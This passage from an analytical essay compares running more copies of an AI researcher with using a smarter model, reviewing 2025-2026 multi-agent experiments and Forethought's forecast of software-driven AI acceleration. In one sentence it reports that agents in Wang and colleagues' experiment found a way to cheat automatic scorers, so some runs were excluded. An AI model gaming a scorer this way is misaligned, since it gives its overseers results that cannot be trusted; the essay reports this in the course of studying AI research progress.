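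They are less sure that the changes in ability are symmetrical. SlowCorp loses everyone above the median, including the few people who may matter most. AutomatedCorp raises the typical employee to the top level but hardly improves on the best people NormalCorp already has. If a few excellent researchers provide most of the value, losing them hurts more than having thousands of them helps. To make the two changes match, AutomatedCorp's best researchers would have to be far better than any human, and they avoid this assumption because it is harder to form intuitions about such researchers.

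The estimate of 20 leaves little room for gains from ability anyway. With α at 0.5, a fiftyfold gain in speed multiplies the pace by about 7. The fiftyfold gain in number multiplies it by a further 1.8 if λ is 0.3, 2.2 if it is 0.4, and 3.2 if it is 0.6, for a total of 13, 15 or 23. To reach 20, the world-class staff would have to contribute a factor of 1.6, 1.3 or less than one, well short of the 2.5 from the survey of eight. Either computing power holds research back more in this estimate than α = 0.5 implies, or the estimate includes very little gain from better researchers.

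### Penalties, and the shape of research

One commenter expected AutomatedCorp to speed up progress ten times rather than 20, because a thousand research groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times. The reply was that having more workers is only one of AutomatedCorp's three advantages. With a harsh exponent of 0.4, 50 times as many workers are worth about as much as the original workers thinking five times as fast, since 50^0.4 is 4.8. The AI workers would also think 50 times as fast, which is a much larger gain. The reply mentioned that they would be more capable too, but did not estimate the size of that gain.

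The person replying recalled the 0.4 exponent from software engineering studies, and it was about the harshest penalty they had heard of. Several of the patent studies found exponents below 0.3. At 0.2, the extra workers would be worth only a 2.2-fold gain in speed, which further weakens the case for more workers but doesn't affect the case for faster ones.

Another commenter thought the disagreement was about the shape of research. If discoveries form a deep, narrow tree, in which most steps depend on earlier ones, extra workers will mostly wait for each other. If the tree is wide, a company with enough computing power can work around any slow step. The commenter suggested building simple models of such trees to find out how much the shape matters. The person who replied preferred to look at how much AI companies already do in parallel and at the exponents economists have estimated.

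Researchers who can see which steps of a project are unnecessary save the most time when the steps must be done one after another, which is also when extra people help least. Suppose a project has 100 steps that each take one person a month. If the steps form ten layers of ten, and each layer depends on the one before, ten people finish in ten months and an eleventh adds nothing. If the steps form a single chain, one person takes 100 months and a second adds nothing. Now suppose abler researchers can see that half of the steps are unnecessary. One of them finishes the chain in 50 months. In the layered project, if they skip half of each layer, five of them can do the work of ten, but it still takes ten months unless they can skip whole layers.

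A third commenter pictured AutomatedCorp differently, as a company with more people who can think for longer between experiments. This commenter expected steeply diminishing returns to longer thinking. They also expected it to be hard to pool the research taste of many people, because researchers acquire taste mostly by running experiments. If so, a company can't make a large, fast workforce more able without the computing power its researchers need to gain experience by running experiments.

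Other objections were about whether SlowCorp is a fair comparison. Each of its researchers would have 625,000 chips and only a week to use them, while today's methods evolved for companies with far fewer chips per person. One commenter argued that a company whose methods had adapted to this imbalance would do much better than SlowCorp, though still worse than NormalCorp, and could not guess by how much. The essay answers a similar worry by noting that AI research has already adapted to a more than ten-million-fold increase in computing power since 2012. But that increase was gradual, and research labour grew along with it.

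### Ability, seniority and access to computing power

The best researchers in a company often have first choice of projects, more computing power, and colleagues who carry out their ideas, so a respondent who compares them with the median researcher is also comparing working conditions. If a company gives its best researchers three times as much computing power as the others, and α is 0.5, this alone makes them 1.7 times as productive. A gap of 3.25 would then shrink to about 1.9 if everyone had the same share. A company made up only of such researchers could not give everyone a triple share. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe their survey as assuming a fixed budget of computing power, but respondents would have had to remove this advantage from their impressions of real colleagues.

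Seniority is harder to separate from ability, because companies promote people partly for their ability, and experience helps make them able. If taste does come mostly from running experiments, a senior researcher's taste really is better, but partly because of the computing power she has used over the years.

The Second Thoughts blog essay *Intermediate Superintelligence* raises the same question about historical geniuses. Its writer leans towards crediting individual talent for some discoveries. Without Einstein, other physicists would probably have found special relativity soon, but general relativity might have taken much longer. Even so, the writer could not say whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI development. The answer depends on whether researchers routinely miss breakthroughs that the existing data would allow.

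Researchers may also judge taste less reliably than they judge finished work. Anthropic built an evaluation called TASTE from experienced researchers' preferences between proposals for AI safety research. High agreement was difficult to get, so the team kept only comparisons on which the researchers tended to agree. Even among those, when another researcher had scored both proposals, the two researchers agreed 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Someone who has watched a colleague's projects succeed or fail for years has better evidence than a single proposal, but must also separate the colleague's choices from luck.

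The people in these surveys were also unusually likely to share assumptions. Forethought found its five interviewees through existing professional networks and considered their views most representative of researchers who expect relatively fast progress. The eight people in the AI 2027 survey were friends of the forecasters. All 13 had worked at leading AI companies, where one successful experiment can improve a product that many people use, so their views on the value of judgement may not apply to other sciences.

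A larger sample would reduce the noise but not these biases, and forecasters would still have to ask about ability separately from numbers. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction. Respondents gave the probability that AI progress would more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. A respondent could give a high probability because they expected such systems to be excellent, or because they expected a company to run a great many of them.

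## Experiments that compare more copies of an AI with a better AI

A developer can put 100 copies of the same AI researcher on a problem, then replace them with 100 copies of a better one and change nothing else. No employer could run this experiment with people. Several groups ran parts of it in 2025 and 2026. Most added copies of a single model, some compared models, and very few did both on the same tasks.

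### Adding copies of one model

Wang, Chen and colleagues (*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, 2026) ran AI agents more than 8,000 times on 12 tasks. These included speeding up code for graphics chips (GPUs), completing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and locating a source of groundwater contamination. Each agent had 12 hours, except on one task, where it had six. Most runs used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model. Some agents worked alone, while others worked in teams of ten that shared a forum where members could post results and read what the rest had tried. In both cases only the best result counted.

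A hundred independent copies did only slightly better than ten. Averaged over the tasks, the score rose as the number of copies to the power of about 0.07, so doubling the copies raised it by about 5 percent. Going from one team of ten to ten separate teams gave an exponent of about 0.12. With 100 agents in total, the teams scored 27 percent higher than the independent copies.

In *Agensh* (2026), up to 128 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol worked together for six hours to reproduce complex software. The share of tests they passed rose from 19.3 percent with one agent to 28.8 percent with 128. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to work as a small company, in which a chief executive agent hires up to eight specialists. The company scored 39.0 percent on a set of olympiad proofs, compared with 23.8 percent for a single agent. Its average gain across 16 benchmarks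 was only 3.6 points, and it did not help with coding. In *AI-Supervisor* (2026), one to seven agents looked for gaps in existing research, and the best gap they found scored about the same at every group size.

| Experiment | Number of copies | Change in score | Exponent on copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, independent agents | 10 to 100 | 4 to 58 percent higher, depending on the task | 0.07 on average (0.02 to 0.20) |
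| Wang and colleagues, separate teams of ten | 10 to 100 | 1 to 136 percent higher | 0.12 on average (0.00 to 0.37) |
| *Agensh*, software | 1 to 128 | 19.3 to 28.8 percent | 0.08 |
| Zarov and colleagues, olympiad proofs | 1 to 9 | 23.8 to 39.0 percent | 0.22 |
| Zarov and colleagues, finance | 1 to 9 | 38.1 to 42.5 percent | 0.05 |
| *AI-Supervisor*, research gaps | 1 to 7 | 4.1 to 4.0 | About 0 |

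These exponents are much lower than the 0.6 that forecasters often use for λ, but they describe test scores, while λ describes the pace of progress. One of Wang and colleagues' tasks allows a closer comparison because its score is how many times faster the agents make an image-recognition network run. On average, a single agent made the network 3.6 times as fast, which is 1.8 doublings in speed. The best of 100 independent agents achieved 2.7 doublings, and the best of ten teams achieved 3.1. Counting doublings as progress gives an exponent of 0.08 for independent copies and 0.11 for teams.

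Every agent on that task had its own GPU for testing, so competition for chips can't explain the low figures. The short period probably explains part of them, because independent copies throw away everything except the best result, whereas a field working for years can start each round from the best result of the last one.

### Large teams and small teams

Single teams of AI agents seem to have a ceiling like the one Trammell proposes for whole fields. Wang and colleagues tested a single team of up to 100 agents on four tasks. On every task, the team's score fell when it grew from 64 to 100 agents, and ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent. The evidence is thin, because they ran the largest teams only once or twice per task, and the forum's index listed only the newest and unread posts for teams of that size.

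Smaller experiments support the same conclusion. In *AutoScientists* (2026), where AI agents organise themselves into research teams, the largest team was never the best. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), each agent building web applications used the least text in groups of about eight, although this doesn't measure the quality of the applications.

A group of 100 agents achieved more after splitting into ten teams, so a limit on the size of one team does not limit the total number of agents that can be useful. But when Wang and colleagues gave each team a manager who assigned the work, the teams did worse than independent agents on three tasks. The workers had to wait for the manager and received no information from one another.

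Training can also improve how well copies work together. Zarov and colleagues' training raised the average score of their AI companies from 46.3 to 51.8 percent across 16 benchmarks. The same company structure lowered the scores of two other models on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. The same number of copies would achieve more if the model were better at teamwork, which is one way greater ability could raise Trammell's ceiling.

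Formulas fitted to small groups can hide such a ceiling. *AIRA_2* (2026) fitted a scaling law to an AI research agent that used one, two, four or eight subagents for up to 72 hours. The formula was required to approach a score of 100 percent as the number of subagents grew, so it could not have shown a lower ceiling.

### More time for one copy

In growth models, faster thinking faces weaker diminishing returns than extra researchers do, but current AI agents don't benefit much from extra time. On a task that involved classifying the nodes of a network, Wang and colleagues' agents scored 52.0 on average after six hours and 52.7 after 12, a gain of about 1 percent. The better of two independent six-hour agents scored 57.6, which is 11 percent above the six-hour average. An agent that thought twice as fast would do in six hours roughly what these agents did in 12, so speed might have added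 little as well. The comparison covers only one task, and the six-hour scores come from partway through the 12-hour runs. An agent that expected to have only six hours might have paced itself differently.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) makes this comparison more broadly, across four benchmarks and four agent systems. It uses Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means winning ten times as often as losing. The best of ten independent attempts beats an eleventh attempt ten times out of eleven, so every tenfold increase in independent attempts adds 400 points. Extending one session can add more than that at first, but the gain eventually falls below it, and starting new sessions is then a better use of computing power. Four sizes of another Qwen model all had the same general pattern, so a larger model alone does not seem to remove the slowdown.

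Longer thinking did better in Zarov and colleagues' experiment. A single agent with as many output tokens (the pieces of text a model writes) as the whole company achieved about four fifths of the company's gain but took about three times as long. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls this kind of extra effort "scaling up" an agent. The term covers only giving the same trained model more computing power, so results about scaling up do not measure what a better model would add.

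Faster thinking is more valuable when experiments are short. In *AutoScientists*, a fixed team of agents tried to improve the training of a small language model, and running experiments on four GPUs instead of one made the work 2.18 times as fast. The agents' thinking and other overhead took the same time however many GPUs they had. If that overhead stayed fixed, even unlimited GPUs would make the work only about 3.6 times as fast. To go faster than that, the agents would have to think faster or need fewer experiments.

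### A stronger model

Wang and colleagues repeated parts of their experiment with stronger models, and on some tasks copies of the weaker model could not match them. On a browser-hacking task scored from 0 to 16, a hundred independent Qwen agents reached 6, and ten Qwen teams reached 7. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger open model, reached the maximum with both independent agents and teams. That score is more than 16 standard deviations above the Qwen agents' average, so no realistic number of Qwen copies would reach it.

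On the proof task, how many weaker agents a stronger one is worth depends on whether the weaker agents share their results. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent beat a team of ten Qwen agents, which averaged 23.2 out of 100. The best of a hundred independent Qwen agents scored only 19.0, so one GPT-5.6 Sol agent was worth more than a hundred of them. By contrast, five GPT-5.6 Sol agents scored 47.9, between the scores of five Qwen teams (45.8) and eight (52.0), so one was worth about 10 to 16 Qwen agents that shared their results. The eight teams cost about as much to run as the five GPT-5.6 Sol agents. At equal cost, Qwen teams won on four of eight tasks.

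These comparisons give the number of parallel copies of a weaker AI that match a better one, but they don't give an exponent for ability. Computing that exponent would require knowing how much more capable GPT-5.6 Sol is than Qwen on a scale that isn't based on the same tasks.

Wang and colleagues explain their results with a simple statistical model. If agents' scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten independent copies scores on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 scores 2.51 above it. A better AI raises the mean, which adds the same amount to the best score at any group size. For a group of ten copies, raising the mean by one standard deviation therefore improves the best score about as much as having ten times as many copies. For a group of 100, the same increase is equivalent to having roughly 26 times as many. The statistical model correctly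 predicted whether teams or independent agents would win on nine of the 12 tasks. It predicted poorly on tasks where many attempts failed outright or scores bunched below an upper limit.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, alone and in groups of up to four agents, for a total of 260 combinations. Models one standard deviation higher on a general capability index had success rates 12.6 points higher. An equivalent increase in the number of agents was associated with a rise of 4.0 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

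That is weaker evidence for better models over more copies than it looks, because Kim and colleagues gave each group the same total budget as a single agent. Each agent in a group of four therefore did less work, so the experiment tests the effect of splitting a fixed amount of work among agents rather than the effect of a developer adding more agents. The uncertainty ranges also overlap, at 3.3 to 21.8 points for capability and −7.4 to 15.5 for the number of agents.

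The results varied widely by task. Groups with a coordinator did 81 percent better than one agent at financial analysis, which divides naturally into separate questions. Groups of independent agents did 70 percent worse than one agent at planning in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last. Adding agents also tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve about 45 percent of a task's problems.

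Better models may therefore leave less for extra copies to add. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores varied so little from run to run that additional runs hardly helped. With DeepSeek, teams beat independent agents on the image-network task by 11 percent with ten agents but by 2 percent with 100. This pattern is partly due to fixed tests, on which a model near the top score has little left to gain. In research, a better model could move on to harder problems, where its copies might again differ in how far they get.

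### Attempts that are easy to check

Researchers first studied the trade-off between stronger models and more attempts in settings where results could be judged perfectly. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), the AI researcher Andy Jones trained programs to play the board game Hex and found that ten times as much computing power for training could replace about 15 times as much for searching through moves during play. The exponent on training was thus about 1.2 times the exponent on search. In 2024, according to Wang and colleagues, Brown and colleagues measured how many more problems a language model solves when it makes many attempts at each one.

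Repeated attempts work well when a program can recognise a correct answer. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 100, then 100 attempts give it a 63 percent chance of at least one success, which the program can pick out. A model that succeeds one time in ten needs only ten attempts for about the same chance. Making a model ten times as likely to succeed therefore has about the same effect as running ten times as many copies, as it would if ability were inside the exponent with the number of copies.

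If the checker also accepts 5 percent of wrong answers, then out of every 100 attempts by the weaker model, it accepts one right answer and about five wrong ones. Only 17 percent of the accepted answers are then right. More attempts don't raise that figure, so no number of copies of the weaker model can match the better model's 69 percent. A checker that accepted only 1 percent of wrong answers would raise the weaker model's figure to about 50 percent.

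In open research, checking an idea can be as hard as having it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that without an automatic scorer, choosing the best team would be a separate problem. On two of their machine learning tasks, agents received no official score while they worked, but the researchers still used the final scores to pick the best result. A laboratory facing an open question could not do that. Automatic scorers can also fail, and Wang and colleagues had to exclude runs on two tasks because agents found a way to cheat. They also cite an earlier result that without a checker, a simple majority vote beats more elaborate sequential methods. But voting won't identify a correct answer that only one copy in a hundred produces.

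The search for research gaps in *AI-Supervisor* is closer to this situation. Its system kept only gaps that several agents supported, so going from one agent to seven cut the number of gaps per task from 6.2 to 3.9. The best gap was no better. In a separate test, merging every agent's list lowered the share of good gaps from 24 to 23 percent, while requiring agreement raised it to 30 percent. The extra copies helped filter ideas but didn't produce better ones.

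### How alike the copies are

Copies of one model make different random choices, but they often get stuck at the same point. On a task that involved speeding up part of a language model, the scores of independent Qwen agents clustered just below 12, and the best of 100 reached 11.8. When agents shared results in teams of ten, the average team reached 13.1, and eight of the ten teams beat the best independent agent.

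Kim and colleagues calculated a redundancy of 0.41 to 0.50 for their groups. They describe redundancy in one place as the share of subtasks that more than one agent did, and in another as the average similarity of the agents' outputs. Under either definition, the overlap was large even in groups of at most four agents.

Communication helps copies build on each other, but it also makes them more alike. On Wang and colleagues' forums, agents agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. This helps a small team catch up quickly but makes a large team converge on one solution. Wang and colleagues cite other research in which language models conformed more to larger majorities and produced less varied ideas after interacting.

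Keeping teams apart preserves some variety, which is probably part of why ten small teams beat one large one. The evidence for other ways to add variety is weaker. In Zarov and colleagues' company, a chief executive agent gives each specialist a role and a job description, so that identical copies accumulate different knowledge. But the company's gains came from the whole arrangement, so they don't show how much the different instructions contributed. Wang and colleagues built each team from copies of one model, so their results don't show whether mixing models would help. A mixture might avoid shared blind spots, but it would also include weaker members if the models differed in ability.

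### An experiment that would separate number from ability

Trammell's proposed experiment with growing groups of agents would measure the penalty on copies. To measure what ability adds, the experiment would also need groups of the same sizes working on the same problem with a stronger model. For example, groups of 1, 4, 16 and 64 agents could each have 12 hours to make a small language model such as NanoGPT train faster, starting from the same code. Progress would be the number of times each group doubles the training speed.

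Comparing single agents would measure the stronger model's advantage independently of how groups perform. Comparing groups of 64 would then show whether that advantage changes when copies work together. Suppose the stronger model makes progress twice as fast alone, and λ is 0.6. If its group of 64 is also twice as fast as the weaker group, the parallelization penalty does not apply to ability. If its group is only 1.5 times as fast, the penalty applies to ability as much as to headcount. If its group is more than twice as fast, that would mean better copies also work together better.

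The experiment should test each group size both with a GPU for every agent and with a fixed number of GPUs for the whole group, because only that comparison can distinguish duplicated work from competition for computing power. Each group should have to choose one result to submit before seeing its final score, so that the experiment tests judgement as well as luck. Newer models may have learned published improvements to NanoGPT during training, so an unpublished variant of the problem would be fairer. Each model would need a team structure that suits it, since Zarov and colleagues' structure helped their own model and hurt two others.

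Running every group five times, with both models and both ways of sharing GPUs, would take about 20,000 agent-hours. Wang and colleagues used about 95,000, but their tasks needed less expensive hardware than many AI training experiments do.

None of the experiments described here includes all of this. Wang and colleagues came closest. They used fixed periods and groups of up to 100 agents, and ran eight of their tasks with both Qwen and DeepSeek. But several of those eight tasks had maximum scores, which hide differences between strong groups, and only Qwen agents worked in teams larger than ten. The researchers were also comparing ways of organising agents, and did not test whether the gap between models changes as groups grow. The *AutoScientists* experiment used the task Trammell suggests, training a small language model, but varied the number of GPUs and kept the agents the same.

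AI companies already run much larger groups. Zarov and colleagues note that OpenAI used around 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Without attempts by smaller groups or a weaker model, that result can't show how much of the success came from the number of agents and how much from their ability.

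## A forecast that converts smarter AI into extra copies

On the proof task, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent was worth between ten and more than a hundred Qwen agents, depending on whether the Qwen agents shared their results. Forethought's forecast needs a single ratio like this for AI research as a whole, because its equations have a term for research labour but none for ability. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, who wrote the forecast, convert each improvement in AI into the number of extra copies that would speed up research by the same amount.

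Forethought considers an AI company where AI has taken over all the research and the supply of chips has stopped growing. It gives a probability of about 60 percent that better software alone would then compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten. Both estimates depend heavily on how many copies of a less capable AI a smarter one is worth.

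### How the forecast works

The forecast starts from the idea production function in which research effort is a blend of labour and computing power. It adds one equation, L = d·S, where d is a constant. Since AI systems do all the research, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research labour. Computing power for experiments stays fixed, so the growth rate of software depends only on the level of software:

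growth rate of S = constant × S^(λα − β)

Forethought calls the product λα "p", and its median value is 0.3. Doubling software doubles labour, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p, or 1.23 at that median. But it makes the next improvements harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^β, or 1.19 at the median β of 0.25. Each doubling therefore makes progress about 3.5 percent faster.

Progress accelerates only if p is larger than β. Forethought writes this condition as r > 1, where r = λα/β is the returns to software research. If r is exactly one, software grows at a constant rate, and if r is lower, each doubling takes longer than the last. Researchers can estimate r from historical data because r is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour doubles. For example, two hundred people working for a year supply twice as much cumulative labour as one hundred.

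Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives the same threshold from a simpler model, in which only cognitive labour drives progress. Without α in the formula, the median values of λ and β would give an r of 2.4 instead of 1.2.

Software can't improve forever, so Forethought also lowers r by the same amount each time software doubles, until r reaches zero at the limit of what software can achieve. The median distance to that limit is 11 years of progress at recent rates, which Forethought converts into 44 doublings. The simulation begins with software improving eight times as fast as it did before AI took over the research.

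Under Forethought's formula with its median values, software doubles about every 11 days at first. After eight doublings, when the pace is only about 16 percent higher than at the start, r falls below one and progress slows. The first year still contains a little more than three years of AI progress, mostly because of the initial jump in pace. The value of r determines whether that jump lasts, and if r is well above one, the jump grows much larger.

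### How Forethought estimates r

Forethought begins with a measurement by Epoch AI and adjusts it five times.

| Step | Change | r |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of training computer vision models | Starting point | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
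| The scale of hardware stops growing | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The starting point is that training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for every doubling of research labour. Epoch AI's preliminary figures for language models were somewhat higher, but Davidson and Houlden considered the difference too speculative to include.

The third row covers techniques such as fine-tuning, prompting and giving a model tools. These could make AI think much faster, but their returns may diminish steeply if the underlying model does not improve. The factor of 1.45 is a judgement between those possibilities.

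Computing power was growing while the historical gains were made, and the next two rows correct for that. The growth let researchers run more experiments each year and be the first to look for algorithms that work only at a new scale. Forethought makes only a modest reduction for experiments, because the most important ones need about as much computing power as training a leading model, and the number of those that companies can run has never grown much. It has some data on the effect of scale. OpenAI found that the efficiency of training to a fixed level of performance doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI's measurement, which allowed models to grow, gave a doubling time of nine months.

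The last row assumes that software has about ten tenfold improvements left before it reaches its limits, and that r falls by the same amount with each one. If r starts at 1.7, it falls by 0.17 each time, and Forethought expects about three of these improvements by 2030.

Most of these factors are guesses, and Davidson and Houlden present the result as a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Every step multiplies r by some factor, including the last, which reduces it by about 30 percent. So r is 0.6 times the capability factor in the second step, which makes it easy to calculate the effect of changing that factor.

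### What a smarter AI is worth in copies

If researchers double the efficiency of AI training, a company can use the same chips to train a model that would previously have needed twice as much computing power. Forethought assumes that this more capable model increases the output from each unit of computing power used to run it by N doublings. The company can also run the new model with √2 times less computing power, which adds half a doubling to the number of copies. The total is N + 0.5 doublings of software for each doubling of training efficiency.

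According to Forethought, small machine learning experiments suggest a total of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden put more weight on the experiments and choose 2. N is then 1.5, so greater capability accounts for three quarters of the total and more efficient running for the rest.

Whether N subjects ability to the parallelization penalty, λ, depends on what "output" means. Forethought defines a doubling of software as any improvement that raises the pace of AI progress as much as doubling the number of parallel copies. By that definition, N is a parallel equivalent and already accounts for extra copies getting in each other's way. But N measures output per unit of running compute. If output means what each copy gets done on its own, then a copy that does twice as much counts as only two copies, and the equation applies λ to a gain that may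 not be subject to that penalty.

The two kinds of evidence probably differ in whether N needs a correction for diminishing returns. A total of 1.7 implies an N of 1.2, the same ratio Andy Jones found between training and search in his Hex programs. Extra search has its own diminishing returns, which this kind of comparison already includes. If the experiments behind the 1.7 are like the Hex experiment, their N is a parallel equivalent and needs no correction. It may still be the wrong number for AI research, because extra copies could duplicate each other's work more, or less, than extra search does in a board game.

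Studies of human productivity usually compare how much individuals get done. Someone who gets twice as much done counts as two ordinary workers in the data, and the forecast would treat her as two researchers who might duplicate each other's work. If λ doesn't apply to ability, she is worth 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2, ordinary researchers. The same conversion divides a number of doublings by λ, which raises the N of 2 from these studies to about 3.3.

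### How much the capability factor matters

The next table shows how r would change under different treatments of capability. The figures are calculated from Forethought's numbers and are not Davidson and Houlden's own estimates. The fourth column gives the change in the pace of progress after training has become ten times as efficient, ignoring the effect of approaching software's limits. The last column keeps the shape of Forethought's uncertainty, with r equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale from a third of its central value to three times that value.

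| Treatment of capability | Capability factor | r | Pace after a tenfold gain in training efficiency | Chance that r exceeds one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smarter AI adds nothing, and only cheaper running counts | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.45 times | 0% |
| A doubling of training efficiency is worth one doubling of copies | 1 | 0.6 | 0.63 times | 27% |
| Machine learning experiments only | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.02 times | 51% |
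| Forethought's choice | 2 | 1.2 | 1.26 times | 58% |
| Human studies corrected for λ, experiments left alone | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 times | 68% |
| All of N corrected for λ | 3 | 1.8 | 2.5 times | 77% |

Progress accelerates if the capability factor is more than about 1.67. The machine learning experiments, which Davidson and Houlden trust more, give 1.7, which puts r almost exactly at the threshold. Their median is above the threshold because they also give weight to the human studies. The human studies are also the evidence most likely to need correcting for λ, which would raise r further.

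The fifth row uses weights of five eighths and three eighths, which make 1.7 and 2.5 average to two. Only the human figure changes, from 2.5 to 3.8, and r rises to 1.5. The sixth row treats all the evidence as if it measured what individuals achieve alone. That is probably too generous if the experiments resemble Hex, so a value between 1.2 and 1.5 fits the description of the evidence better than 1.8.

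The size of the correction depends on λ, and Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence for its value. Correcting all of N gives an r of 1.4 if λ is 0.8 and 2.1 if λ is 0.5. A lower λ means a larger parallelization penalty, which raises r here because it takes more ordinary researchers to match one able one. Another forecaster compared estimates with Davidson and found that they differed mainly in how much weight they gave to rising capability. The forecaster thought this mattered most if the penalty is large.

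The discount for computing power might also not apply to ability, for example if smarter AI systems designed more informative experiments. N would then be divided by 0.3 instead of 0.6, which gives a capability factor of 5.5 and an r of 3.3. Forethought's range extends to 3.6, so it includes this possibility, although it has little weight in the central estimate.

The sampling procedure is harder to defend, because Forethought draws p and r independently from their ranges. Davidson and Houlden argue that their best evidence is about r itself, so a higher p should lead them to infer a higher β, not a different r. This holds for the part of r that comes from counting researchers and measuring efficiency, but not for the part that converts ability into copies. A gain in ability that makes progress 1.5 times as fast is equivalent to twice as many copies if p is 0.6, and to 15 times as many if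 p is 0.15. A low p should therefore go with a high r, and the simulation doesn't include that connection.

### Faster thinking

The forecast exempts thinking speed from λ when estimating the initial speed-up, which is why a thirtyfold increase in speed gave a factor of 5.5 and a thirtyfold increase in numbers only 2.8. After that, the simulation has only one kind of labour, with an exponent of 0.3, so speed is no longer exempt.

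Suppose better software cuts the cost of running AI to one-sixteenth. A company that used the whole gain to run more copies would make research about 2.3 times as fast, because 16^0.3 is about 2.3. If it could instead use the whole gain to make its existing copies think 16 times as fast, research would go four times as fast, because only α would apply. If it split the gain evenly, with four times as many copies thinking four times as fast, research would go about three times as fast.

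The two rules can be consistent, because Forethought intends software to be measured in parallel equivalents. A copy that thinks twice as fast should then count as 3.2 copies, or about 1.7 doublings of software. The estimate of r doesn't clearly do this. It counts the half doubling from running models on less compute only as extra copies, although some of the saved compute could go towards speed. If all of it did, the capability factor would rise from 2 to about 2.3 and r to 1.4. The 1.45 for improvements after training includes some allowance for faster thinking but doesn't separate this from the other gains.

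The difference hardly matters for the initial speed-up. The formula gives 15, but Forethought uses a median of eight, with a range from two to 32. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure partly because weaker AI systems will have made the easiest improvements before AI fully takes over the research.

### Whether any number of copies can equal a genius

When Davidson presented the forecast online, one reader questioned converting ability into copies. The historical data describe what happens when a field adds more human researchers. The reader argued that a few months into an intelligence explosion, the best AI researchers might do things in a month that almost no number of humans could do in that time. A person who could remember and understand the entire internet would approach problems differently from everyone before her, and might find many ideas that were easy for her and nearly impossible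 for anyone else. This could happen again each time a new AI became the most intelligent researcher in the world, so past experience of how quickly ideas run out would be a poor guide to what such a researcher could find.

Davidson agreed that most of the progress would probably come from smarter AI, since a company that already ran huge numbers of copies would gain less and less from running more. He defended the forecast by pointing out that it compares an ordinary researcher with a slightly better one and chains many such steps together, rather than comparing a crowd with a genius directly. For illustration, he supposed that a gain of one standard deviation in productivity is worth three times as many researchers and makes progress 1.5 times as fast, and that every further standard deviation has the same effect. A genius might eventually speed up progress ten times, which no number of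 average people could match, but the forecast would still be right about the speed.

He said the forecast makes two unrealistic assumptions that he hopes roughly cancel out. It converts ability into copies, and it assumes that adding copies keeps helping without limit. The second assumption is absurd for literal copies, as Trammell's ceiling suggests, but reasonable if most of the "copies" stand for ability and gains in ability keep helping at the same rate.

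The algebra supports him if the forecast uses the same exponent to convert ability into copies and to penalize extra copies. Ten standard deviations of ability would make progress 1.5^10, or about 58, times as fast. The forecast counts this as 3^10, or about 59,000, times as many copies. Raising that number to the power 0.37, the exponent that turns 3 into 1.5, gives 58 again. The conversion and the penalty cancel, so λ has no effect on what ability contributes. The forecast then gives the same answer as one that puts ability outside the exponent, even though its equation appears to put ability inside.

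The cancellation fails if the two steps use different exponents. With the simulation's median exponent of 0.3, 59,000 copies would make progress only 27 times as fast. Davidson's numbers were only an example, but the forecast itself would contain the same kind of error if its N measured what individuals achieve alone.

The defence also depends on each standard deviation adding as much as the last. Davidson guessed that gains would grow near the top, because the most able researcher has no rivals for the ideas that only she can find. He suggested testing this by comparing the tenth-best researcher with the best, instead of the median with the best. The AI Futures Project's survey of 12 people later found about the same gain per standard deviation near the top as lower down, which fits his simpler assumption of equal gains better than his guess. But all 12 were judging human researchers, and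 the reader's objection was about AI systems beyond the human range.

### Checking the conversion against a survey

In his reply, Davidson also worked out that the forecast implicitly assumes AI researchers make progress about four times as fast when effective compute for training increases tenfold. With a capability factor of two, a tenfold increase multiplies software by 100, and 100^0.3 is about four. He compared this implied speedup with independent evidence.

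For the comparison, he used the AI 2027 survey about a company of only the best researchers and Greenblatt's guess at how much effective compute separates them from median ones. Greenblatt's figures imply that going from a median researcher to the best of a thousand takes between two and three tenfold increases in effective compute. He got a speed-up of only 1.5 for each tenfold increase, far below four.

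Another commenter pointed out that Davidson had used the wrong survey figure, 2.5, which compares a real company with one made up entirely of top researchers. Improving an AI system raises every copy from one level to another, so the right comparison was between an all-median company and an all-top one, for which the survey figure is 6.25. Davidson accepted the correction, which raised the speed-up from 1.5 to 2.2.

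With the earlier speed-up of 1.5 for each tenfold increase in effective training compute, doubling that compute would speed up research by 13 percent, while doubling the number of copies would speed it up by 23 percent. Davidson thought it seemed wrong that more copies should help more than a better model trained with twice the compute. With the corrected figure of 2.2, the better model speeds up research by 27 percent, slightly more than the extra copies do.

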